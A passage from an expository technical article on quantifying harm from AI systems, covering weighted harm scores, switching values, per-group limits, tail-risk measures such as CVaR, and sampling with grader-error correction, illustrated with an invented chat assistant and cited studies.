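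 the calculated risks depend on severities that the researchers assigned by judgement, in powers of ten. They gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and Epstein-Barr virus, a common and mostly mild infection, a severity of 100. Since Epstein-Barr virus was far more frequent among donors, its calculated risk is 900 times that of HIV. Anyone who finds this absurd will dispute the severities, and with them the standard against which the matrix did well.

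Vatanpour and colleagues would still use matrices to inform decisions, but not to drive them. The Ministry of Defence similarly recommends a matrix as a "coarse sift" early in a project, to find the issues that need proper analysis. It warns against using one to check whether a system meets a quantitative target, because the risk can vary by a factor of 100 within a single cell. An analyst can also split one kind of accident into several that each look less risky, and an operator could do the same with harm classes. Ease of communication is a weaker reason to use matrices than it seems. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments with 2,699 people, in which matrices did not always convey risks better than text. For the invented assistant, a matrix could help the operator decide which harm classes to measure first, but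 not whether version A or B is safer.

### A score that resembles expected harm

A formula with decimals can also fall short of expected harm. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, describe a program that supervises a robot arm. It takes a written description of a task and computes an "ethical risk" score. If the score reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of doing the task. The score is

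R = 0.6 × p(unsafe) + 0.2 × (1 − the larger probability) + 0.2 × the variance of the probabilities

The probabilities come from a small language model that the researchers trained to label everyday actions as morally acceptable or unacceptable. So p(unsafe) is the model's confidence in a label, which may be quite different from the chance that somebody gets hurt. The formula also has no severity term, so two tasks get the same score if the model is equally confident that they are unsafe, even if one might spill some water and the other might crush a hand.

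The other two terms measure uncertainty, and with only two labels they move in opposite directions. As the model goes from giving each label a probability of one half to being certain, the middle term falls from its maximum to zero and the variance rises from zero to its maximum. Part of the "risk" therefore rises as the model becomes more certain that a task is safe.

The researchers describe the weights as "empirically set" and give no value for the threshold. In their validation data, the model missed 419 of 1,285 unacceptable actions, about a third. The score might still be useful for deciding when to stop the arm, if tests showed that it separated dangerous tasks from safe ones. But adding up the scores from 1,000 tasks would not estimate the number or severity of injuries.

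### Reporting the weight at which the answer changes

If a money loss has a weight of 1 and an unsafe reply has a weight of w, version A scores 30 + w per 100,000 conversations and version B scores 10 + 2w. A lower score is better, so A scores better than B only if 30 + w < 10 + 2w, which means w must be greater than 20.

| Weight of an unsafe reply (w) | Score of A | Score of B | Better version |
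|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 20 | B |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | Tie |
| 100 | 130 | 210 | A |

If the operator publishes only the bottom row, A looks far safer, and readers can't tell that the result depends on the weight. They need to know the *switching value*, the weight at which the preferred option changes, which is 20 here. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, covers switching values alongside sensitivity analysis.

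People who disagree about the weight can still agree on the choice, as long as their weights are all on the same side of the switching value of 20. The operator can also translate the switching value into terms that are easier to judge. Twenty losses of 40 dollars come to 800 dollars, which, at 14.2 million dollars per statistical life, equals a 1 in 17,750 chance of causing a death. Anyone who accepts that valuation, and thinks an unsafe reply to a user at risk of suicide is more likely than that to cause a death, should prefer A.

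The switching value equals the extra money losses under A divided by the extra unsafe replies under B, here 20 ÷ 1, so it is only as accurate as the measured rates. If B's true rate of unsafe replies were 1.2 per 100,000, the switching value would be 100, and at a rate of 3 it would be 10. At a rate of 1 or less, B would be better whatever the weight. The operator should therefore report that A is better if one unsafe reply is worse than 20 money losses, but that the true figure could be from 10 to 100.

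The same method works for a threshold. If the limit were 100 points per 100,000 conversations, A would pass if w was at most 70, and B if w was at most 45. The result is harder to interpret with more classes of harm. Suppose A also causes 4 disclosures of personal data and B causes 2, each with weight v. Then A is better only if w exceeds 20 + 2v, so a reader has to judge both weights.

### Prices for some harms and caps for others

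Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a way to avoid weighing some harms at all. RADE stands for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency, and it scores a whole system, including any searches, checks and human reviewers around the model. They divide harms into those with a "defensible" common unit, such as wasted staff time, and severe harms that people can only rank, such as a dangerous clinical error or a disclosure of sensitive data. The expected cost per request is

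C = cost of running the model + cost of retries + cost of human review + Σ pₖLₖ

where pₖ is the probability of harm k, Lₖ is the damage it does, and the sum covers only the priced harms. The score is then

RADE = U − λC

where U is the average value of correctly completed requests and λ converts cost into the same unit as value. The operator looks for the system with the highest score among those that satisfy pₖ ≤ εₖ for every severe harm, where εₖ is a cap. Other conditions limit delay, computing resources, and how much private data leaves the permitted boundary. A high score can't compensate for a broken cap.

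Abbas and colleagues subtract cost from value instead of dividing value by cost, because a ratio favours systems that do very little very cheaply. In their example, a correct answer is worth a dollar, and one system completes 20% of requests at 1 cent each while another completes 90% at 10 cents each. The ratios of value to cost are 20 and 9, which favour the nearly useless first system. The differences are 19 cents and 80 cents, so subtracting ranks the second system higher.

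Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, but the invented assistant illustrates how the scheme works. The scheme puts a price on money losses, so A causes 1,200 dollars of priced harm per 100,000 conversations and B causes 400. It puts a cap on unsafe replies. If the cap is 1.5 per 100,000, only A is allowed. If the cap is 3, both are allowed, and B scores better if the versions are otherwise equal, because its extra unsafe reply doesn't enter the score. An operator that maximises the score under this cap therefore has no reason to reduce unsafe replies from 3 to 2, and it has a reason to let them rise from 1 to 3 if that saves money elsewhere.

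A nonzero cap also implies a judgment about how much money preventing a severe harm is worth. If a regulator knows that A and B are the only options and sets the cap at 3, it has declined to accept 800 dollars in extra losses to prevent one unsafe reply. With a cap of 1.5, it would have accepted those losses. Abbas and colleagues call a severe harm "a budget to respect, not a cost to trade". This is true for the operator, which can't exceed the cap however profitable that would be, but the regulator has still traded money against harm unless it set the cap without considering costs. A cap of zero would avoid the trade, but the assistant could probably meet it only by refusing to talk to users at risk, which can also harm them.

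One fix is to give severe harms a minimum dollar value as well as a cap, so that reductions below the cap still count. Abbas and colleagues already allow caps on harms that have a dollar value, but they leave severe harms out of the sum because adding a severity score to dollars gives a total with no meaningful unit. An operator that accepts this reasoning could instead publish the rate of each severe harm, and report the switching value whenever two versions both meet the caps.

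How harms are sorted into the two groups matters as much as the caps. Because the operator has an interest in the outcome, Abbas and colleagues say it should not set the groups, prices or caps alone. They suggest involving regulators, independent overseers or the affected communities, depending on the field, and ask that the choices at least be published with reasons. They also say that damage must include what users and third parties lose, not just what the operator has to pay.

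Under their default rule, a harm counts as severe if the people it affects did not accept the risk, or if the value assigned to it rests only on assumptions. Disclosure of a stranger's address clearly qualifies. The money losses might too, since few users of a chat assistant have knowingly accepted a risk of bad financial advice. If so, the score would no longer include any harm to users, and only the caps would protect them. The rule needs to define acceptance, because an operator that could choose its own definition would probably count agreement to its terms of service.

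### One number or a list of limits

A single number makes it possible to compare model versions by their total harm. Under a list of limits, two versions that both pass are equally acceptable, even if one causes half the harm of the other. Publishing a single number also makes an operator easier to hold to account, because the operator can't choose each year to advertise whichever harm happened to fall. A single number also makes trade-offs consistent. If an operator spends $80,000 to prevent an unsafe reply in one product but won't spend $800 to prevent one in another, it could prevent more unsafe replies by moving the money.

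These advantages depend on fixed weights. An operator that can revise the weights each year can improve its score without improving the system, and few readers would notice. Setting a separate limit for each harm avoids having to weigh privacy against money, and it shows which harm got worse. AWS's *Consider trade-offs between release criteria*, advice from Amazon's cloud-computing business, tells developers to set thresholds for each potential harm, work out where meeting one makes another harder to meet, and record the reasons for their final choices.

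A drawback of a list of separate limits is that a system can fail for being slightly over one limit, even if it is far safer than its rivals in every other respect. Without weights, nobody can say whether that is a good result. For the invented assistant, it is better to cap unsafe replies and disclosures separately and add up only the money losses, which already share a unit. Versions A and B would first have to meet both caps. If they did, the operator should still explain to its users why it valued one unsafe reply at more or less than 20 money losses.

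## Harm concentrated in some groups or in rare large losses

Suppose an assistant causes 30 financial losses per 100,000 conversations, and its operator has set a threshold of 40. The assistant passes, even though a tenth of its users write in a language that the model handles badly and suffer 120 losses per 100,000 conversations. Everyone else suffers 20. If users in both groups average the same number of conversations, the overall rate is 0.1 × 120 + 0.9 × 20 = 30.

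The smaller group's rate is three times the threshold. Of the 3,000 losses a month, 1,200 fall on these users, so 10% of users bear 40% of the harm. Their rate could rise to 220 before the average exceeded 40. The average would also exceed 40 if the group grew to more than 20% of traffic, even with no change in the model.

### Why adding up individual harms can mislead

Expected harm adds up everyone's risk, so a given total counts the same however it is distributed. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues argue that this can give unacceptable answers. They imagine two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. The first harms only members of an identifiable group, such as poor African-Americans, while the second harms what is effectively a random selection. Most people would object far more to the first policy, even though the totals are equal.

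Adding up harms also lets many small ones outweigh a grave one. If a moderate headache counts as any harm, enough headaches must add up to more harm than one premature death. The philosopher Norcross, whose example Beckers and colleagues discuss, claims that most people would consider the death worse than any number of headaches.

One alternative is to replace each person's probability of harm, p, with a weighted value w(p) before adding. Suppose one policy is certain to harm one person, and another gives each of n people a 1-in-n chance of the same harm. The expected harm is 1 in both cases. If w(p) = p², chosen here for illustration, the first policy scores 1 and the second scores 1/n, so concentrated risk counts as worse. But Heidari and colleagues, who proposed this approach, use a function that overweights small probabilities, so spread-out risk counts as worse.

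Beckers and colleagues show that some preferences make sense only if people treat small probabilities as zero. In their example, driverless cars could halve the risk of a fatal crash, from 1 in a million trips to 1 in 2 million, by driving at 80% of the speed limit. Buyers still prefer the faster car after hearing the figures. A weighting function that sets small probabilities to zero can describe this preference, but it would be a bad rule for an operator, because a 1-in-2-million chance of death per conversation means an average of five deaths a month across 10 million monthly conversations.

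Their other proposal is easier to turn into a compliance condition. The analyst lists in advance the groups that a policy must not harm disproportionately, adds up all the individual harms, and adds a penalty α if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the overall average by more than β. The groups need not be demographic and could include, for example, the residents of a neighbourhood next to a new freeway. For the assistant, the gap is 120 − 30 = 90 losses per 100,000 conversations, so any β below 90 triggers the penalty.

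The penalty is the same size whether the gap is slightly above β or ten times β, so an operator that can't avoid it has no extra reason to narrow the gap. An operator can also escape the penalty by making the system worse for everyone else. If β is 50, raising the majority's rate from 20 to 70 brings the overall average to 75 and the gap to 45, so the penalty no longer applies.

### A separate limit for each group

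A fixed limit on each group's rate of harm gives an operator no reason to make the system worse for other groups. Abbas and colleagues recommend that caps on severe harms hold within each affected group and for low-value requests, as well as on average. They include low-value requests because an operator that maximises revenue will tend to use more computing power and do more checking on the requests that earn the most.

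Checking a separate limit for each group requires much more data. Even if they find no losses, reviewers need about 7,500 random conversations to show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 40 per 100,000. Only about 750 of those would come from the assistant's smaller group, so reviewers would need about 75,000 to get 7,500 from that group, unless they could tell in advance which conversations belonged to it. Language is easy to identify from a log, but the operator may not know its users' race, age or health.

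Testing many groups also raises the chance of at least one mistake. Suppose the operator tests 20 groups with independent samples and publishes a list of those that passed. If every group is over the limit and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one appears on the list is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, giving 0.25% per group here. The minimum sample then doubles to about 15,000 conversations per group.

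The correction is unnecessary if the system passes only when every group passes. An unacceptable system has at least one group over the limit, and that group has at most a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the system does too. However, this rule makes safe systems more likely to fail. If each safe group has a 10% chance of failing by bad luck, a system that is safe for all 20 groups will fail 88% of the time.

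*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tests group limits on models that can decline to answer. The method gives each question an uncertainty score and lets the model answer only if the score is below a cutoff. It chooses the cutoff from labelled examples so that an upper confidence bound on the error rate stays within a limit, here 10%. The paper compares a single cutoff for all questions with separate cutoffs for easy, medium and hard ones, using the Bonferroni correction. The comparison used 1,172 multiple-choice science questions, split at random 500 times into one half for setting the cutoffs and one half for testing.

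| Model | Questions answered, one cutoff | Questions answered, group cutoffs | Splits over the limit, one cutoff | Splits over the limit, group cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85% | 48% | 11% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 48% | 9% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29% | 8% | 9% | 3% |

When the researchers changed the mix of question groups between calibration and testing, the error rate under the single cutoff exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Group cutoffs protect against such changes, but mostly by making the model answer fewer questions. Qwen's error rate on the questions it answered fell to 1.8%, far below the permitted 10%. In a real assistant, some of those refusals would be harmful. The groups are also levels of difficulty, not groups of people, and the researchers gave no separate cutoff to groups with fewer than 30 examples. Thirty examples without an error are just enough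 to support a 10% limit at 95% confidence, before any correction, and the assistant's limit is 250 times stricter than that.

*Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in systems that combine a model that reasons at length with one that does not. With a guarantee only on the overall loss of performance, some groups had losses above the target. Separate guarantees for each group brought those losses below it.

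### The four-fifths rule

US employment practice has used a group threshold for decades. The *impact ratio* is

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate

Federal agencies generally regard a ratio of selection rates below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 60 of 100 male applicants and 21 of 50 female applicants, the selection rates are 60% and 42%. The ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70, which is below 0.8.

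The four-fifths rule is unreliable for small groups. Suppose an employer hires half of a large group and 2 of 6 applicants from a small one. The ratio is 0.67, but one more hire from the small group would raise it to 1. Even if each applicant in the small group had a 50% chance of being hired, the employer would hire two or fewer about a third of the time. When the numbers are "too small to be reliable", the regulation, reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), lets agencies consider a longer period or results from similar uses elsewhere. Agencies may also find adverse impact even when the ratio is above four-fifths, if the difference is significant both statistically and in practice, so the rule is closer to a screening test than a fixed limit.

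New York City's law on hiring tools uses the same ratio but sets no passing threshold. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reports that auditors must calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but that the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process. Combining categories produces very small groups. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) lists several that each make up less than 2% of the city's population. If applicants matched the population, each of these groups would have fewer than six people among 300 applicants.

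An auditor can compute the ratio without knowing which applicants were qualified. This makes it practical, but it also means the ratio doesn't show whether a tool judged anyone correctly. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that make decisions about people, therefore also reports how often a decision changes when only the name on a profile changes, and a difference in scores that may exist even when the decisions are the same.

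The four-fifths rule can miss large differences in rare harms when it is used to compare rates of favourable outcomes. In the assistant's smaller group, 99.88% of conversations cause no loss, compared with 99.98% for everyone else. The ratio of these rates is 0.999, well above the 0.8 threshold, although the smaller group suffers losses six times as often. An operator should compare the harm rates directly and also limit each group's rate, since a ratio can improve when harm rises in the better-off group.

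### Equal averages with different worst cases

Group limits would not distinguish between two assistants that have the same expected loss, spread evenly over their users, but differ in the size of each loss. Suppose one causes a $40 loss in 3 of every 10,000 conversations, and the other causes a $12,000 loss in 1 of every million. Both have an expected loss of 1.2 cents per conversation. In a month of 10 million conversations, the second causes only 10 losses, but each could take all of someone's savings.

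*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst stated fraction of cases. If f is that fraction, the formula is

CVaR = the minimum over c of [ c + average of max(0, loss − c) ÷ f ]

The c that gives the minimum is the loss at which the worst fraction begins, known as the *value at risk*. In the worst millionth of conversations, every user of the first assistant loses 40 dollars and every user of the second loses 12,000 dollars.

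| Worst fraction of conversations | CVaR with many small losses | CVaR with few large losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.20 dollars | 1.20 dollars |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40 dollars | 120 dollars |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 40 dollars | 12,000 dollars |

In the top row, CVaR does not distinguish the two assistants. Fewer than 1% of conversations cause a loss under either, so the worst 1% contains all the losses, and CVaR equals the expected loss multiplied by 100. For rare harms, the chosen fraction has to be smaller than the harm rate. Value at risk alone is even worse because it does not account for the size of losses beyond the cutoff. At 1 in 10,000, it is 40 dollars for the first assistant and zero for the second.

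A *frequency-consequence curve* removes the need to choose a single fraction. The horizontal axis shows the size of a loss, and the vertical axis shows how many losses of at least that size occur in a year. Both axes are usually logarithmic. Engineers draw such curves for dams and chemical plants, with deaths per accident on the horizontal axis. A regulator can draw a limit line on the same graph and require the whole curve to stay below it.

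The slope of the line determines how strictly it limits large losses. If the permitted number of losses falls tenfold for each tenfold increase in size, both assistants get the same result, because 36,000 losses of 40 dollars and 120 losses of 12,000 dollars both total 1.44 million dollars a year. If the permitted number instead falls a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in size, a line that permits 62,500 losses a year of 40 dollars or more permits only 0.7 a year of 12,000 dollars or more. The first assistant then passes with its 36,000 smaller losses, while the second fails with its 120 larger ones.

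### Why a sample average misleads

Suppose reviewers could learn the true loss in each of 100,000 random conversations. For the first assistant, they would find about 30 losses, and their estimate of the expected loss would typically be within about 20% of the truth. For the second, they would find no loss 90% of the time and so estimate the expected loss at zero. If they found one, they would estimate 12 cents, ten times the true figure.

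The problem is harder when losses have a *heavy tail*, which means that very large losses are rare but still common enough that a few of them make up much of the total. In a Pareto distribution, a standard example, the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)ᵃ, where m is the smallest loss and a lower a means a heavier tail. With a = 1.2, the worst 1% of losses account for 46% of all the money lost. A sample of 50 losses has a 60% chance of containing none of that 1%, so its average will usually be too low. The usual margin of error is unreliable here because it depends on the variance, which is infinite when a is 2 or less. When a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too, so there is no finite expected loss to estimate.

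Nobody has measured the distribution of losses from AI systems well, but there are reasons to expect a heavy tail, with rare large losses making up much of the total. *RealHarm* (2025), a review of publicly reported failures of language-model applications, found only two cases in which financial loss was the main harm to the company running the system. In one, a factual error by Google's Bard in a promotional video contributed to a $100 billion fall in the market value of Google's parent company. The loss fell on shareholders, and it is hard to say how much of it the error caused. Any average that includes this case mostly reflects that one event. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed as people use agents for more consequential work. Insurers would then have to hold much more capital for the same expected loss. In the extreme case, selling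 more policies would increase their exposure to catastrophe faster than it increased their premiums.

### Tail measures for language models

Researchers have started to report CVaR for language models. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models, and three other language models scored the replies for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. They combined the scores into a single risk figure and averaged it over all prompts and, for CVaR, over the worst 5%. They argue that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail, but their main results don't support this. The models rank in the same order by average and by CVaR, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro (average 0.46, CVaR 3.50) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (average 0.45, CVaR 3.78) swap neighbouring places. The scores are also ordinal, as Abhishek and colleagues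 acknowledge, so their averages have the same weakness as averages of severity levels.

Other methods keep tail losses below a limit. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) computes upper confidence bounds on average and tail losses to choose between prompts. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) filters replies instead. A program that needs little compute scores each reply for toxicity, and the system rejects replies above a cutoff. The researchers use human-rated examples to choose a cutoff at which an upper confidence bound on the CVaR of the human ratings meets the target, even if the program's scores are inaccurate. When the scores are inaccurate, the model has to generate more replies before one passes.

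A test of this method on Llama 2 7B used 60% of 10,000 prompts to set the cutoff and the other 40% to check it. CVaR stayed within the targets, which ranged from 0.15 to 0.35 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1. However, the test used a second toxicity classifier in place of human raters, and the smallest tail it covered was the worst 10%. The guarantee also assumes that future prompts resemble the ones used to set the cutoff.

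In a later paper, *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, the same four researchers (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) removed that assumption by adjusting the cutoff after every round of replies. They tested the method on Llama 3.2-3B with a CVaR target of 0.1 for the worst 15% of rounds. CVaR stayed close to the target even when they made the replies steadily more toxic or introduced sudden jumps. A fixed cutoff was much stricter than necessary.

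The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. It requires losses to have a known maximum, and the permitted excess over the target shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. In comparable guarantees on an average, the excess shrinks faster, in inverse proportion to the number of rounds itself. With the constants in the proof, the permitted excess after 10,000 rounds is still about 0.14, which is more than the target. For the worst millionth, the guarantee would be meaningless at any realistic volume of use.

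Another approach is to forecast how risky the worst query a system receives will be. If a share F of queries have a risk at or below some level, the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds that level is 1 − Fⁿ. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimated F from 30% of a set of 7,725 queries and reliably predicted this chance for the other 70%. The forecast covered a little over twice as many queries as the estimate used, whereas the operator of the invented assistant would need a forecast covering millions.

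### When expected harm is enough

None of these methods gives the operator a usable CVaR for the worst millionth. Even a full month of the assistant's traffic contains only ten such conversations, and a random sample would probably miss them all. It would be more practical to limit the number of losses above a stated size, such as 1,000 dollars, which the operator could count from complaints, legal claims and follow-up with users. Some victims never report a loss, so the count would be a minimum, but one 12,000-dollar loss might be enough to start an investigation.

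Expected harm can be enough on its own when no single loss can be large, no group's rate of harm is far above the average, and the same users don't lose money repeatedly. Losses also need to be roughly independent, because a faulty update that costs 3 million users 40 dollars each on the same day is a disaster even though each loss is small. The assistant with 40-dollar losses would meet these conditions if the losses fell evenly on its users. The version that harms one language group six times as often would not meet them, and its operator should set a separate limit on that group's rate.

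## Estimating how often harm occurs in live use

So far the invented assistant has come with its harm rates attached. A real operator has to estimate them, and nobody can read 10 million conversations a month. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the exposure. For the assistant this is a whole conversation, because some harms only show across several messages.
2. Draw a *probability sample*, in which every exposure has a known chance of selection and none has a chance of zero.
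3. Grade each sampled exposure as a harm event or not.
4. Correct the result for the grader's errors.
5. Report the estimate with an interval that covers both the luck of the sample and the uncertainty about the grader.

### Why complaints cannot replace a sample

Suppose 3,000 of the assistant's conversations cause harm each month and 150 of the users affected complain. The operator then makes the complaint button easier to find, and the next month 300 complain, although the amount of harm hasn't changed. The operator can't convert complaints into a harm rate unless it knows what share of affected users complain, and it needs a sample to learn that share.

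The share of cases that users report also differs between harms. Users who have come to believe something false, like some in Sharma and colleagues' study, see no reason to complain. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, an image-sharing service, where some users look for forbidden content and don't report it when they find it. Across Pinterest's policies, the measured rate of violations correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports.

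Public incident databases also lack a count of exposures. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, collected 7,714 incidents from four such databases to check an expert ranking of security risks. Three language models sorted the incidents into categories, and human checks found that the share of correct labels ranged from 13% to 93% depending on the category. For incidents of harm to people, as opposed to security flaws, Lambros and Wilson couldn't measure what share of cases the models had found in 16 of the 20 categories, so they assumed about 1%. They describe the data as drawn from whatever reaches public databases and give it a weight of only a quarter in the final ranking.

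Complaints and incident reports are still worth reading because they can reveal harms that nobody had thought to define, as well as the rare large losses discussed earlier.

### Sampling risky conversations more often

Suppose the assistant's operator counts conversations in which a reply misstates the fees or risks of an investment, and the true rate is 3 per 10,000. Reviewers would find about 6 such conversations in a simple random sample of 20,000. If they found 6, the 95% interval would run from about 1.1 to 6.5 per 10,000, which is too wide to be much use.

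Reviewers can learn more from the same effort if they look where harm is likely. Suppose an automatic risk score marks 100,000 of the 10 million conversations as high-risk, and these contain 2,700 of the month's 3,000 harm events. Reviewers read 10,000 high-risk conversations and 10,000 low-risk ones, and find about 270 harm events, nearly all in the high-risk conversations. Dividing 270 by 20,000 gives 135 per 10,000, which is 45 times the true rate of 3 per 10,000, because high-risk conversations make up half the sample but only 1% of all conversations.

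*Reweighting* removes this bias. Reviewers read 1 in 10 of the high-risk conversations and 1 in 990 of the low-risk ones, so each high-risk conversation they read counts as 10 and each low-risk one as 990. The 270 high-risk events then represent 2,700, and the low-risk sample adds the other 300 on average. The 95% margin of error falls from about 2.4 per 10,000 to about 1.1.

Individual estimates vary around that average. About three times in four, reviewers will find no harm in the low-risk sample, and the estimate will be near 2,700. If they find one case, the estimate rises by 990. An operator that skipped the low-risk conversations altogether would never find out how much harm its risk score misses.

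### How Pinterest measures violations every day

Pinterest has run a system of this kind daily for over a year. It measures content that users see on the site, not replies from an AI model, but the statistical problem is the same. Dobi and colleagues define prevalence as the share of views on a given day that went to content breaking a given policy:

prevalence = Σ CⱼYⱼ ÷ Σ Cⱼ

where Cⱼ is the number of views of item j, and Yⱼ is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't. A post with a million views counts a million times as much as a post with one, and a post that nobody saw doesn't count. This is a rate per view, and the share of people who see at least one violation in a day can be much higher.

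To draw the sample, the system gives each item a weight:

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

Here s is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models, ν and γ control how much views and risk affect the weight, and ε is a small positive number that ensures that low-scoring items can still be selected. In production ν and γ are both 1, so the weight is roughly views times risk. New items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median. An item's chance of selection on each draw, p, is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

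The estimate then divides each sampled item's views by p:

estimated prevalence = Σ (CᵢYᵢ ÷ pᵢ) ÷ Σ (Cᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

If two items have equal views and risk scores of 0.8 and 0.1, the riskier one is eight times as likely to be sampled and, when sampled, gets one-eighth the weight.

A poor risk score therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the score in a simulation with 300,000 items, the interval grew 63% wider, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average. They also found that raising γ from 0, which ignores risk, to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%. At 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1, because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated the result. In production, taking risk into account raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy.

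Pinterest labels the sampled items with a language model that can read both images and text. The model follows a written policy that experts have reviewed. Pinterest starts using a new metric only after the model passes two tests. The model must reach a minimum quality on a *gold set*, a collection of items that policy experts have labelled. The prevalence computed from its labels must also be close enough to the figure from a majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, people check a random part of each day's sample, and Pinterest repeats the gold-set test with fresh items.

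Repeating the test matters because models differ a lot in the share of violations they find. In one policy area, Claude Opus 4.6 found 14 percentage points fewer of the violations than a single trained reviewer did, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4 points more. If an operator switched from Claude to Gemini, its measured harm rate would rise even if what users saw stayed the same.

Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each of three policies that Dobi and colleagues describe. The system stores how the views of each item divide between countries and parts of the site, so one sample can provide a separate estimate for each. The assistant's operator could use the same method to check its separate limit on each language group, although the estimate for a small group would still have a wide interval.

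All five authors work at Pinterest, which keeps the actual prevalence levels confidential. Outsiders can rerun the simulations but can't check any of the published rates.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

A grader makes two kinds of error. Its *sensitivity* is the share of true harm events that it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless exposures that it flags. The flagged rate combines them:

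flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models as graders:

true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

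Suppose the assistant's grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 5 per 10,000, and the true rate is 3 per 10,000. The grader flags 2.7 true cases and 5 false ones in every 10,000 conversations, or 7.7 in total. Most of its flags are wrong, even though it labels more than 99.9% of conversations correctly. The correction subtracts 5 from 7.7 to get 2.7, then divides by 0.9 to recover the true rate of 3 per 10,000.

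The estimate is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. If the grader's false positive rate is really 6 per 10,000 rather than 5, the same 7.7 flags imply a true rate of 1.9, which is more than a third lower. A similar error in sensitivity has little effect. With a sensitivity of 0.8 instead of 0.9, the estimate would be 3.4.

Dobi and colleagues give an approximate formula for the variance of the corrected rate, where V stands for the variance of each estimate:

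V(corrected rate) ≈ [V(flagged rate) + rate² × V(sensitivity) + (1 − rate)² × V(false positive rate)] ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)²

When harm is rare, rate² is tiny and (1 − rate)² is nearly 1, so most of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false positive rate. Suppose the assistant's grader labels a million conversations, and people label a random 20,000 of them to measure its errors. The corrected estimate is 3 per 10,000, plus or minus about 3.6. Uncertainty in the false positive rate accounts for over nine-tenths of the variance here, so having the grader label another million conversations would barely narrow the margin.

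Wide intervals also appear when the behaviour is common. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) applied the same correction to tests of whether language models express authoritarian attitudes. It computed the intervals by *bootstrapping*, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the existing data and recalculating the result each time. It resampled both the models' answers and the human labels used to test the graders. For one Qwen3 model, the corrected rate on open-ended answers was 40%, with an interval from 26% to 80%.

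If risky content is harder to label, error rates measured on a convenient test set will be wrong for live traffic, so Dobi and colleagues measure them on items from the same daily sampling design. Pinterest still reports the uncorrected rate by default. It applies the correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the flagged rate, or when the gap between model and human labels grows nearly as large as the smallest change the metric is meant to detect. That is reasonable for tracking a trend, but an operator that has to show that a rate is below a fixed limit needs the corrected rate and its interval. For the assistant's grader, the false positive rate is 65% of the flagged rate, well above the level at which Pinterest applies the correction.

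### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

*Prediction-powered inference* starts from the model's labels on a large sample and uses human labels on a small one to correct them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a 2023 paper in *Science* by Angelopoulos and colleagues for the method. In its simplest form,

estimate = average model label in the large sample + average of (human label − model label) in the small sample

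with 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. Suppose the grader flags 7.7 per 10,000 in a million conversations. In the 20,000 that people also label, the grader flags 15 and people find 6 harm events. The average difference is −9 in 20,000, or −4.5 per 10,000, so the estimate is 7.7 − 4.5 = 3.2 per 10,000. The operator doesn't need to know the grader's sensitivity or false positive rate, although the small sample must be random.

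The method works well when the model's labels are good. But the assistant's grader makes more errors than there are harm events, and subtracting those errors adds so much noise that the operator would get a better estimate by ignoring the model's labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a related formula that avoids this problem. It replaces each model label with the estimated chance that a person would call the conversation harmful. In the example, a flag counts as 0.35, because 2.7 of every 7.7 flags are correct.

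The table compares these methods for the invented assistant. In every row, people label 20,000 conversations and the true rate is 3 per 10,000. The margins are approximate.

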